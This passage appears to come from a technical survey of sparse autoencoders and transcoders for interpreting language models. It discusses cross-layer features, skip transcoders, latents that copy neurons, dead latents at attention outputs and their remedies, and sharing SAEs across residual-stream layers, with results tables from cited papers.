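Spreading a feature across many neurons weakens the effect of the nonlinearity, though. A feature of length 1 spread evenly across 100 neurons gives each an input of only 0.1, and GELU is almost linear for such small inputs. The feature has to be √100 = 10 times as large for each neuron to respond as nonlinearly as it would if the original feature were on that neuron alone. Larger features interfere more with others, so spreading works best when few features are active together.

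### Features written by several layers

In a deep model, the outputs of several MLPs may each hold part of one feature, a problem known as cross-layer superposition. McDougall and colleagues point out that SAEs trained on each layer separately can then represent the feature incompletely.

Suppose ten layers each write a tenth of a feature whose final size is 1. Leaving the feature out of the reconstruction adds a squared error of 1 in the residual stream, but only 0.1² = 0.01 at any one MLP output. With the L1 penalty from the earlier example (λ = 0.6), an SAE with perpendicular directions sets every value below 0.3 to zero and subtracts 0.3 from the rest. It would give the complete feature a value of 0.7, but set each of the ten parts to zero. A TopK SAE would also drop a part if k larger features were active in the same output.

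McDougall and colleagues rescale activations before training so that their mean squared length is the same at every site. This helps when a layer's whole output is small, but not when one feature is small compared with the others in the same output. An SAE can miss such a feature and still score well. McDougall and colleagues measured a lower delta loss for MLP-output SAEs than for residual stream SAEs, but if a layer writes only a tenth of a feature, leaving out that tenth adds little to the loss. Researchers who want the whole feature can train on the residual stream or use a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents can write to several layers.

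Another complication is where exactly the MLP output should be read. Gemma 3 normalises it before adding it to the residual stream: it divides y by the root mean square of its entries, r(y), and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. If y is a sum of directions fᵢdᵢ, the normalised output is

Σ (fᵢ / r(y)) (g ∘ dᵢ),

where g holds the gains and ∘ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The same latents could in principle describe both versions, but with different directions and with values that depend on everything else in the output. McDougall and colleagues read MLP outputs after this step, so their SAEs reconstruct what the residual stream actually receives. An SAE trained on one side will not work properly on the other without conversion. FVU can also differ between them, because the gains change how much each coordinate counts.

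### Transcoders and the skip connection

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but takes the MLP's input x and tries to match its output y:

ŷ = Df + c

L = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λS(f)

Transcoders are attractive mainly for tracing computations through several layers. McDougall and colleagues explain that the direct connection between latents in two transcoders is linear when attention patterns are held fixed. Researchers can therefore calculate how strongly an earlier latent drives a later one from the earlier latent's value and output direction and the later latent's input direction. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 latents each for this kind of analysis in Alibaba's Qwen 3 models.

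A sparse transcoder is poorly suited to one part of an MLP's behaviour. If 32 latents are active, small changes in the input can move the output in at most 32 independent directions, as long as the same latents stay active. A real MLP can respond in many more. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore added a direct linear path from input to output, making a skip transcoder:

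ŷ = Df + c + Wx

At the start of training, they set D and W to zero and c to the average MLP output. The latents then do not have to reproduce the linear part of what the MLP does on every input.

They compared these designs with SAEs on MLP outputs. They used TopK and 8 billion training tokens throughout. For the interpretability score, a language model judged whether marked tokens fitted a description of a latent, as in the experiments with random transformers. The loss columns show the percentage by which the model's prediction loss rises with the dictionary in place. They trained plain transcoders only on the smallest model.

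| Model | Latents | k | Score: SAE | Score: transcoder | Score: skip | Loss: SAE | Loss: transcoder | Loss: skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 32 | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 64 | 71.8% | 83.7% | 86.9% | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 32 | 78.4% | – | 89.5% | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 77.2% | – | 85.7% | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
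| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 80.5% | – | 84.6% | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

Plain transcoders had more interpretable latents than SAEs but damaged the model's predictions more. With a skip connection, they did better on both measures. Extra parameters probably don't explain the improvement, because the skip matrix W adds only 5.3 million weights to about 604 million for Gemma 2 2B. But W is a dense matrix that nobody has interpreted, so part of the improvement comes from moving some of the computation out of the latents. SAEs and skip transcoders did about equally well on sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents can identify a concept.

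McDougall and colleagues found the same advantage on Gemma 3. At a given L0, transcoders and cross-layer transcoders both had a lower FVU with skip connections than without. They also traced the computation behind Gemma 3 1B's answer to one prompt, an invented organisation's name followed by the start of its abbreviation. With skip connections, fewer latents accounted for a given share of the total influence on the answer. This result is suggestive, but it comes from a single prompt.

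### Testing transcoders against known neurons

Better predictions and readable latents do not show whether a transcoder has found the units that the MLP uses. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a language model in which those units are known. The five-layer model was trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight largest activations at each token, so its output is always a sum of at most eight known directions.

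The SAE and the transcoder trained on the middle layer each had 8,192 latents and k = 8. The transcoder had a normalised error of 0.01, compared with 0.038 for the SAE. The average cosine similarity between each true output direction and the most similar learned one was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE.

This is a surprisingly poor result for the SAE, since the data fit its assumptions exactly. The outputs are sparse sums, and the dictionary has the right width and sparsity. Korznikov and colleagues argue that an SAE can reach a low error with convenient directions that the model does not use, while the transcoder also has to predict from the input which neurons will fire.

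The transcoder may have an unfair advantage because it has the same form as the MLP it imitates. Korznikov and colleagues changed its sparsity to k = 4 and k = 16 and tried BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs, and it stayed well ahead each time. But all these versions are fairly similar to a sparse MLP, and ordinary language models have dense MLPs. Even in this favourable setting, the cosine similarity was 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees.

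### How faithful transcoders are in ordinary models

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) makes the most serious criticism of transcoders. It examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many of their latents are close copies of single neurons. Shabalin also worked on the 2025 paper that recommended transcoders.

In these models, each neuron multiplies two values computed from the input, so its activation can be positive or negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, which gives 20,480 units per layer in Gemma 3 4B. They counted a latent as a copy of a neuron if its input and output directions both had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with that neuron's corresponding directions.

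Latents that copy neurons are rare in early layers but common in late ones. In the late layers of Gemma 3, they make up 5.9% of the dictionary for the 1B model and 37.1% for the 27B model. They fire much more often than other latents, so they account for a much larger share of all latent activations, 57.9% and 82.8% respectively. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the growth in dictionary share with model size to the fixed width of the transcoders, since larger models have more neurons to copy. The 5.9% is close to the 4% that Nanda found in 2023, although the sites and criteria differ.

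Some of the copied neurons affect the model's performance. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the contributions of those involved in addition reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

The other latents did worse on two tests of faithfulness. One used the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in the MLP's input change its output. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron copies alone also scored about 0.3, while the remaining latents alone scored about 0.05. A transcoder can therefore predict the MLP's outputs well and still be wrong about how they would change if the input changed slightly. Circuit tracing depends on getting those changes right. The Jacobian test covers only small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not check larger interventions.

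For the other test, they trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in random seed and counted the latents that appeared in both. The last column shows that count minus the neuron copies.

| Dictionary width | Latents found with both seeds | Of these, neuron copies | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 2,200 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 3,400 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 5,400 |
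| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 7,800 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 11,500 |

Shabalin and Piotrowski stress that a dictionary of a million latents has only about as many stable latents (ones that recur across seeds) as the MLP has signed neurons. But their figures also show that stable latents that don't copy neurons increase fivefold as the dictionary widens, until they outnumber those that do. This does not fit well with the suggestion that neuron copies may be the only consistent structure transcoders learn. These other latents are still only about 1% of the widest dictionary, so most of its latents depend on the seed.

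They also tested the neurons as a replacement for the MLP, keeping only the most active ones at each token. This worked badly without correction. After they trained a linear map to adjust the output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original model's than with a transcoder, although the reconstruction error was higher. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the map's training directly rewarded accurate predictions, while transcoders are normally trained only to reconstruct outputs.

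Transcoders kept a clear advantage for narrow concepts. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the strongest example for the selected transcoder latent contained the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while for neurons it almost never did. Transcoders can also separate meanings that neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several unrelated meanings are active, and some transcoder latents combine two to four neurons into a cleaner unit for the colour. It is uncertain whether the model itself uses such units.

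Shabalin and Piotrowski made the link between latents and neurons easier to see by initialising each latent's input direction from a randomly chosen neuron, with a little noise. With about 256,000 latents, this raised the share whose input direction was close to a neuron's after training (a cosine similarity above 0.5) from 11% to 92%. Training also reached the same loss sooner and left fewer dead latents. They recommend considering this initialisation and comparing any new dictionary with the 64 or so most active neurons at each token, a baseline that needs no dictionary training.

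## Attention outputs and their unused dimensions

Researchers train attention SAEs on activations from either before or after the output projection, the last matrix in the attention layer. SAEs trained on activations from after the projection can end up with an unusually large share of dead latents, which never fire. One likely reason is that the attention output varies very little in many of its dimensions.

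### Before or after the output projection

Joining the attention heads' results end to end gives a vector z, which the output projection W maps to the attention output Wz. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on z in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. Gemma Scope and its successor from McDougall and colleagues also use z, while Llama Scope uses Wz.

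File names do not reliably indicate which site an SAE uses. On *gemma scope 2 4b it*, Google's download page for the newer suite, one group of SAEs is named "attn_out_all", although these SAEs read activations before the projection.

Kissane and colleagues expected to find the same features on either side, because a linear map such as W changes the directions in a sparse sum but not their coefficients. They chose z because each decoder direction there consists of one slice per head. The length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the latent, so the share of latent i that belongs to head k is

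hᵢₖ = ‖dᵢₖ‖ / Σⱼ ‖dᵢⱼ‖.

If a layer has three heads and a latent's slices have lengths 0.8, 0.6 and 0, the shares are 57%, 43% and 0%. The projection mixes the slices, so an SAE trained on Wz does not give these shares directly.

At both sites, researchers can also calculate which tokens made a latent fire. Before the activation function, the latent's value is a sum of contributions from the heads. With the attention pattern held fixed, each head's contribution is a sum over earlier tokens.

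Training one SAE on all heads together, instead of one per head, also allows for features that are spread across several heads.

Results from the two sites are not directly comparable, because training minimises ‖z − ẑ‖² before the output projection W and ‖W(z − ẑ)‖² after it. If W doubles one direction and shrinks another to a tenth, errors of size 1 in these directions add equally to the first loss but add 4 and 0.01 to the second. An SAE trained on z may therefore use latents for information that barely reaches the residual stream. In the Gemma models, a normalisation step after the projection changes the scale again. FVU and the share of dead latents can differ between sites for these reasons alone. Within one model, delta loss is a fairer comparison because it measures the effect on the same predictions.

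### What Kissane and colleagues found

The first detailed study of attention SAEs covered all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, one layer of a two-layer model and one layer of Gemma-2B, a predecessor of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the GPT-2 SAEs had 24,576 latents, and each trained overnight on a single A100 GPU. With 3 to 21 latents active per token, they avoided 76% to 99% of the increase in loss caused by zeroing the attention output.

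Kissane and colleagues inspected 30 latents from each SAE and found a clear explanation for 80% of those in GPT-2 Small. The share was lowest in layer 8, at 60%, and reached 97% in three of the early layers. The Gemma-2B SAE did worse despite an L0 of 90. It recovered 75% of the loss, and 66% of its inspected latents were interpretable. This is weak evidence that larger models are harder to train SAEs on, since it comes from one SAE trained with a different loss function. With only 30 latents, the 95% confidence interval for the 66% runs from 47% to 83%. The interpretability percentages also exclude dead latents.

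Many latents reflected attention's role in carrying information forward. Some tracked whether the current sentence was a question, others the general topic. Hundreds were for induction, or continuing a sequence that has already appeared. For example, after "blackboard" has occurred once, a later "black" makes "board" a likely next token. One latent fired on exactly this pattern when "board" was the predicted token. It did not fire when "board" was predictable only from the meaning, as in a sentence about fingernails on a chalkboard. In a million tokens, the researchers found 68 places where the pattern occurred but the latent did not fire, and in all of them "board" was clearly the wrong prediction.

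Kissane and colleagues used the head shares to study all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, examining the ten latents most strongly attributed to each. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of heads do at least two different jobs. The estimate rests on human judgement of a small sample, but they confirmed one case without an SAE. Removing one head in layer 10 raised the loss more than removing any other head in that layer, both for copying digits and for completing web addresses.

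The researchers used the same approach to explain why layer 5 has two induction heads that seem redundant. The latents suggested that one of them mainly handles cases where at least two tokens in a row match the earlier text. When the researchers broke the longer match by changing one token, this head's average attention to the token to be copied fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other head's average remained at 0.43.

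A third case concerned sentences in which John and Mary go to a shop, John gives something away, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. Earlier work had shown that some heads pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but not what it encoded. The latents suggested that it records whether the name came before or after "and". When Kissane and colleagues changed the names and moved them around but kept this relation, 93% of the model's preference for the right name remained. When they only replaced "and" with "alongside", 43% remained. In all these cases, the researchers used the SAE to form a hypothesis that they could then test without it, and such tests are stronger evidence than readable latents alone.

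The length of the text also affects how well an attention SAE seems to work. In Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that the reconstruction error rises from almost zero at the first tokens and levels off after about 100. They suspect that attention does more when there is more context. Kissane and colleagues trained on sequences of 128 tokens, so most of their activations came from the early positions, which are easier to reconstruct.

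### Counting the dimensions in use

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces*, asked how many dimensions the activations at each site really use. They revised the paper in February 2026 under the title *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*. Their main measure is the effective rank. To compute it, one collects many activations (10 million tokens in their case), subtracts the mean, and finds the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of the resulting matrix. Each singular value is proportional to the standard deviation of the activations along one principal direction. Then

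pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

If n singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is n. If activations with four dimensions have singular values 8, 4, 2 and 2, the shares of their sum are ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, and the effective rank is about 3.4. The variance is more concentrated than the singular values because it is proportional to their squares, so the first direction holds 64/88, or 73%, of the variance.

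In Llama-3.1-8B, attention outputs have an effective rank of about 60% of the width, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The table shows effective rank as a percentage of width for middle layers of several models, calculated from Wang and colleagues' figures.

| Model and text | Width | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, mixed text | 768 | 67% | 92% | 85% |
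| Pythia-160M, mixed text | 768 | 57% | 77% | 86% |
| Pythia-2.8B, mixed text | 2,560 | 65% | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed text | 2,560 | 44% | 58% | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese text | 4,096 | 58% | 87% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B, code | 4,096 | 59% | 85% | 49% |

The gap between attention and MLP outputs appears in every row and does not grow with model size. The claim that attention outputs have the lowest rank of all three sites is less secure, because the residual stream has a lower effective rank in Qwen3-4B, and in Qwen3-8B on code. A few very strong directions in the residual stream could produce this result, since they reduce the shares of all the others.

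The model makes little use of the remaining dimensions, though they are not completely empty. Wang and colleagues kept only the strongest quarter of the principal directions of an attention output in Llama-3.1-8B and recovered 95% of the loss relative to zeroing the output. To recover as much, they needed 78% of the directions for the MLP output and 86% for the residual stream.

### Why the rank is low

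The low rank could come from the heads or from the output projection. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues took a direction e of length 1 in the attention output and wrote the variance along it as a product. With v = Wᵀe,

Var(e · Wz) = ‖v‖² × Var(v · z / ‖v‖).

The attention output's variance along a direction depends on how much the heads' results vary along the corresponding direction and how much the projection stretches or shrinks that variation. Along the output's strongest directions, the variance depends mainly on how much the heads' results vary, while along the weakest it falls off mainly because the projection shrinks them.

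Overlap between heads is an intuitive explanation for the unused dimensions. Two heads that can each write to a plane in a four-dimensional space could together cover all four dimensions, but if their planes share a line, they cover only three.

If the projection causes the low rank, SAEs trained on activations from before the projection should be less affected. Wang and colleagues trained all their attention SAEs on the output after the projection, so their results on dead latents may not apply to Gemma Scope, whose attention SAEs were trained on activations from before it.

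### Dead latents at equal width and sparsity

Among the Llama Scope SAEs, Wang and colleagues found that those trained on activations with a lower effective rank tended to have more dead latents. These SAEs all have the same width and a similar L0, which makes the comparison between sites more useful. They also trained new SAEs on attention outputs and the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B at several widths and sparsity levels, and counted a latent as dead if it did not fire over 10 million tokens. The table gives the share of dead latents in SAEs with 32,768 latents.

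| Layer and site | Effective rank | L0 = 32 | L0 = 64 | L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 15, attention output | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
| 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

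Attention SAEs have many more dead latents in every comparison, and making them wider helps little. At layer 15 with an L0 of 32, increasing the width from 16,384 to 65,536 latents raises the number of live latents only from about 5,100 to 8,400.

Effective rank does not explain all of the variation, however. The residual streams at layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, yet at an L0 of 32 one SAE has 45.7% dead latents and the other 0.3%. At an L0 of 128, the attention SAE at layer 23 has more dead latents than the one at layer 15, despite its higher effective rank. The share of dead latents also seems to depend on training details. In another set of runs at layer 15 with the same width, Wang and colleagues' ordinary TopK SAEs had 37% dead latents at k = 60 and 27% at k = 70, well below the 54.7% in the table at an L0 of 64.

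Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe how low-rank activations can cause dead latents. When nearly all the variance lies in a few directions, the latents aligned with those directions always fill the k places in a TopK SAE, and the rest never fire. In the genome model Evo 1, four of 4,096 principal directions hold 99% of the variance. Even after Simon and colleagues removed the effect of the mean activation, 73% of latents were dead before training began.

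This probably doesn't fully explain the attention results. Simon and colleagues expect serious trouble when the effective rank is below about 2% of the width, and attention outputs are far above that. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Simon and colleagues use the covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues correspond to squared singular values. In the example with four dimensions, squaring lowers the effective rank from 3.4 to 2.3. But squaring may not close such a large gap, and they studied only residual streams.

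### Starting inside the active subspace

Wang and colleagues' remedy, active subspace initialisation, changes only the weights with which training starts:

1. Take a batch of activations and subtract their mean.
2. Find the principal directions and keep the strongest ones. Wang and colleagues kept 768 of 4,096 and found that anything from 256 to 2,048 worked.
3. Give each latent a random decoder direction, then remove the part that lies outside the space spanned by the chosen directions. If V has these directions as its columns, D becomes VVᵀD.
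4. Set the encoder to the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent starts by detecting the direction it writes.

Training then proceeds as usual and can move the latents out of the subspace. The table shows averages of three runs at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 latents and k = 50. The auxiliary loss from Gao and colleagues, the standard remedy for dead latents, trains them to reconstruct what the live latents miss.

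| Training | Dead latents | Normalised error | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 16,144 | 0.334 | 0.0084 |
| With auxiliary loss | 55 | 0.322 | 0.0080 |
| With active subspace initialisation | 4 | 0.317 | 0.0078 |

The method eliminated almost all the dead latents without an extra loss term. The number of live latents nearly doubled, but reconstruction error fell by only 5%.

Starting in a random subspace of the same size made the SAE worse on every measure, so the choice of directions matters. This experiment is better evidence than the correlation across Llama Scope because Wang and colleagues changed the starting directions and observed the effect. It still does not prove that low rank causes latents to die in ordinary training, as they acknowledge.

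The restriction does not seem to make the latents less interpretable. In a blind rating of 50 latents from each kind of SAE, on a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 3.54 with the new initialisation and 3.52 without it. The reconstruction error in the neglected dimensions was also about the same.

### A million latents and SparseAdam

At 32,768 latents, the new initialisation alone reduced the share of dead latents from 49% to 0.01%. With a million latents, 87% of the latents in an ordinary TopK SAE were dead. The initialisation reduced this share too, but left more dead latents than the auxiliary loss did. Wang and colleagues got the share below 1% by combining the initialisation with SparseAdam, a version of the Adam optimiser. The optimiser therefore becomes important as the dictionary grows.

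Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient (the momentum) and one of the squared gradient. It moves the weight by the learning rate times the first average divided by the square root of the second. Adam updates both averages at every step, even for latents that did not fire and have a gradient of zero.

This makes the updates for rare latents too large. If a latent fires in one batch out of 100, each time with gradient g, the average squared gradient settles near g²/100, so Adam divides by about g/10. Each firing then moves the weight by about ten times the learning rate in total, and 90% of this movement happens in later batches, when the latent is inactive. SparseAdam updates the averages and the weights only when the latent is active, so each firing moves the weight by about one learning rate.

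The movement is too large because the average squared gradient is so small. Wang and colleagues describe the problem as momentum that accumulates while a latent is inactive, but strictly speaking, the momentum fades during that time.

At large widths, SAEs with the new initialisation alone had more dead latents than SAEs with the auxiliary loss, but lower reconstruction error. Wang and colleagues conclude that the latents revived by the auxiliary loss contributed little.

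### Where the initialisation helps less

The results at other layers are weaker. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, the initialisation left 5,308 of 32,768 latents dead, compared with 98 for the auxiliary loss. Wang and colleagues suggest that 768 starting directions may be a poor fit for this layer because its effective rank is lower. At layer 26 of Qwen3-8B, the initialisation left 566 latents dead, compared with 66 for the auxiliary loss. The new method still had the lowest reconstruction error in all four additional tests, but its advantage over the auxiliary loss ranged from only 0.1% to 3%. On the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, where few latents die anyway, it made almost no difference.

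The method partly worked for Lorsa, which replaces an attention layer with many sparsely active heads. The share of dead heads fell from 68.4% to 40.5%, and the error fell from 0.130 to 0.121.

For extremely low-rank activations, such as those of Evo 1, Simon and colleagues prefer whitening, which rescales them to vary equally along all principal directions. Whitening removed the remaining dead latents in every low-rank case they tried. Active subspace initialisation needed more aggressive settings there than Wang and colleagues had tested, and its benefit was unclear.

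Some recipes, including the one for Llama Scope, start with many active latents and reduce the number during training. Wang and colleagues found that their initialisation gave little or no benefit in this case, with either TopK or JumpReLU, because the latents drift out of the active subspace while L0 is high. For such recipes, they suggest projecting the activations onto their strongest principal directions and training on this smaller representation until L0 reaches its target. One can then merge the projection into the SAE's weights and continue training in the full space.

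## The residual stream: accumulated content and repetition across layers

Most SAEs for large models are trained on the residual stream, where dead latents are usually less of a problem than at attention outputs. The main difficulty is repetition when researchers want SAEs at many layers. Each block adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so neighbouring layers hold much of the same content, and a separate SAE at each layer has to learn it again.

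### What one SAE covers

Coverage explains the preference for training SAEs on the residual stream better than width does. Later blocks receive information from earlier ones only through the residual stream, so an SAE placed after block 16 of Llama-3.1-8B has access to everything the first 16 blocks passed on. Covering the same content at the sublayer outputs would take 32 SAEs, two for each block, plus the token embeddings. The residual stream is narrower than the MLP's hidden layer, but MLP outputs are just as narrow.

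The drawback is that a latent shows that something is present, but not which sublayer put it there. Let e be the latent's encoder direction and h the residual stream. Before the bias and the activation function, the latent's value is

e · h = e · (token embedding) + Σ e · (attention outputs) + Σ e · (MLP outputs),

where the sums run over all sublayers up to that point. Suppose a latent for French text has a value of 3.0 after block 10, with 0.4 from the embedding, 1.9 from attention in block 3 and 0.7 from the MLP in block 8. The SAE gives only the total. Researchers can calculate the separate terms if they also record the sublayer outputs. Even then, a large attention term may mean that the attention layer copied the information from another token, where an earlier sublayer had computed it.

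### Choosing a layer

An SAE's quality depends heavily on the depth of the layer it is trained on. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs with 46,080 latents at three layers of GPT-2 Small. At a similar L0 of 69 to 75, the delta loss was 0.016 at layer 2, 0.144 at layer 6 and 0.202 at layer 10. The layer 2 SAE also had more live latents (41,000) than the other two (26,000 and 28,000), so depth was not the only difference. Still, the result agrees with the earlier GPT-2 suites, in which later layers needed more latents per token.

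Early layers are therefore easier to reconstruct, but Heap and colleagues' results on Pythia suggest that they probably hold fewer abstract features. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) point out that the last layer's output represents only the next-token prediction, and they left that layer out when comparing SAEs across layers.

Large projects have mostly chosen layers by rule of thumb, such as the middle layer for Claude 3 Sonnet and five sixths of the way through for GPT-4. For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues trained residual stream SAEs with about 16,000 and 256,000 latents at every layer, but trained SAEs with a million latents at only four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth.

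Researchers can test where a model uses the information relevant to a specific task. One method, activation patching, copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures how the answer changes. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) used patching on multiple-choice questions to select layer 9 of the chat version of Gemma 2B, halfway through its 18 layers.

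The best layer for a task may also have no SAE. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a benchmark on controlling the output language of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the selected method without an SAE used layer 20 and scored 84.5, while the selected SAE method used layer 25 and scored 42.3. The methods had different layers available, so we can't attribute the gap to the SAE alone.

### How much neighbouring layers share

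Suppose a block adds an update that is perpendicular to the residual stream and 30% as long. The cosine similarity between the stream before and after the block is then 1/√(1 + 0.3²) ≈ 0.96. If the update is also unrelated to the earlier content, the old stream accounts for 1/1.09, or 92%, of the variance in the new one.

Adjacent layers in real models are also similar. Lawson and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between these layers rose with model size, even after they subtracted each layer's mean activation.

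Learning the same content again at each layer takes many parameters. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) report in *Group-SAE* that an SAE for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B with an expansion factor of 32 has about 1.07 billion parameters. Covering the residual stream at all 32 layers would take about 34 billion, more than four times as many as the language model has. Researchers would also have 32 separate dictionaries, with no labels to show which latents correspond across layers.

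### One SAE for every layer

Lawson and colleagues trained a single SAE on residual stream activations from all layers, treating each layer's activation as a separate training example. They standardised the activations and used the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) as the reconstruction loss, because ordinary squared error would give more weight to layers with larger activations.

Training a single SAE on n layers takes about as much compute as training n separate SAEs on the same tokens. But it produces one dictionary with far fewer parameters in total, and each latent has the same direction at every layer.

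With k = 32, an expansion factor of 64 and a billion tokens, the shared SAEs had an FVU between 0.08 and 0.11 on five Pythia models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. On the three where Lawson and colleagues also trained separate SAEs with the same settings, the shared SAEs did about as well at each layer. Results were worse for Llama 3.2 3B, with an FVU of 0.30, and for Gemma 2 2B, with an FVU of 0.21 and a delta loss of 1.48, even after 2.5 billion tokens. Gemma 2 2B is only slightly wider and deeper than Pythia-1.4B, where the delta loss was 0.49, so size alone probably does not explain the difference.

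Lawson and colleagues found that, for a single prompt, most latents were active at only one layer, and that layer could differ from one token to the next. They had expected latents to become active at some layer and stay active in later ones, since the residual stream carries information forward.

They measured this with the variance of the layer number, weighted by how strongly the latent fires at each layer. If a latent fires only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another, with equal strength, the variance is zero for each token but 9 for the two together. On average, the variance for a single token was roughly 1% to 10% of the latent's overall variance.

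A latent can be active at several layers on each token and still produce such a low percentage. In a 12-layer model, if a latent is equally active at all layers overall, the variance of its layer index is 11.9. If it is active at three neighbouring layers on any given token, the variance for that token is 0.67, about 6% of the total. Ghilardi and colleagues also found that latents in their shared SAEs typically peak at one layer but spread substantially to adjacent ones.

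It is unclear why latents don't persist across more layers. The model might gradually change the direction it uses for a feature. To test this, Lawson and colleagues used existing linear maps to translate each layer into the coordinates of the last one. Latents then stayed active over somewhat more layers per token, but the overall pattern remained. They also looked for near-copies of a latent serving different layers and found few pairs with very similar directions. New content might also displace a latent whose feature is still present, because each activation is encoded with only 32 latents.

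### Sharing an SAE within a group of layers

If latents mostly spread to nearby layers, it makes sense to share an SAE among those layers only. Ghilardi and colleagues choose the groups in three steps:

1. Measure the average angle between the activations at each pair of layers, using 10 million tokens.
2. Start with every layer in its own group and repeatedly merge the two groups that are closest, where the distance between groups is the largest angle between any of their layers.
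3. Find the largest angle within each group and average these over the groups. Use the smallest number of groups that keeps this average below 0.2, on a scale where 1 means 180 degrees.

They set the limit at 0.2, or 36 degrees, because reconstruction worsened faster beyond that point in their experiments. They give the last layer its own SAE because reconstruction errors there follow a different pattern.

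Each group's SAE trains on a billion activations, each from a randomly chosen layer in the group. If running the language model takes compute A and training one SAE takes compute T, using G groups instead of one SAE for each of L layers reduces the total from A + LT to A + GT.

The table compares this method with two alternatives that use the same compute, namely groups of nearly equal size and a smaller SAE for every layer. All SAEs used TopK with k = 128. The loss columns give the percentage increase in the model's prediction loss. Compute savings are relative to a full-size SAE for every layer.

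| Model | Compute saved | FVU: grouped by angle | FVU: equal groups | FVU: smaller SAEs | Loss: grouped by angle | Loss: equal groups | Loss: smaller SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 42.5% | 0.108 | 0.114 | 0.115 | 6.01% | 5.40% | 7.37% |
| Pythia-410M | 53.3% | 0.138 | 0.145 | 0.146 | 5.94% | 6.01% | 7.10% |
| Pythia-1B | 53.7% | 0.182 | 0.189 | 0.188 | 6.43% | 6.63% | 8.10% |

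Grouping layers by angle improves FVU, but equal groups do about as well on prediction loss, so most of the improvement in loss comes from sharing larger SAEs. Full-size SAEs for every layer were still better, with an FVU about 0.015 lower and a loss increase about 0.6 percentage points smaller. Automated interpretability scores were similar with and without grouping. Ghilardi and colleagues tested only Pythia models of up to a billion parameters. Layers are more similar to each other in larger models, so grouping could work at least as well there, but this needs testing.

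A more cautious option is to keep one SAE per layer but start each from the trained weights of a neighbouring layer's SAE. Ghilardi and colleagues had already found that SAEs can transfer to both earlier and later layers, although reconstruction gets worse as the angle between the layers grows. But the nearest layer is not always a safe choice. When Lawson and colleagues applied single-layer SAEs to other layers of Pythia-410M without retraining, they saw a sharp change in error between the SAEs trained on layers 4 and 5.

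### Training only on what is new

Another way to avoid repetition is to remove the predictable content before training. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, fit a linear map with an offset from one selected layer to the next, and train the later SAE on what the map fails to predict. If h is the activation at the earlier layer and h′ the activation at the later one, the SAE's target is

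r = h′ − (Ah + c).

To reconstruct the later activation, they apply the same map to the earlier reconstruction and add the SAE's output:

ĥ′ = Aĥ + c + r̂.

The first selected layer had an ordinary SAE. Fitting the maps took 500,000 tokens, while training each SAE took 500 million. All the SAEs used BatchTopK and had 65,536 latents.

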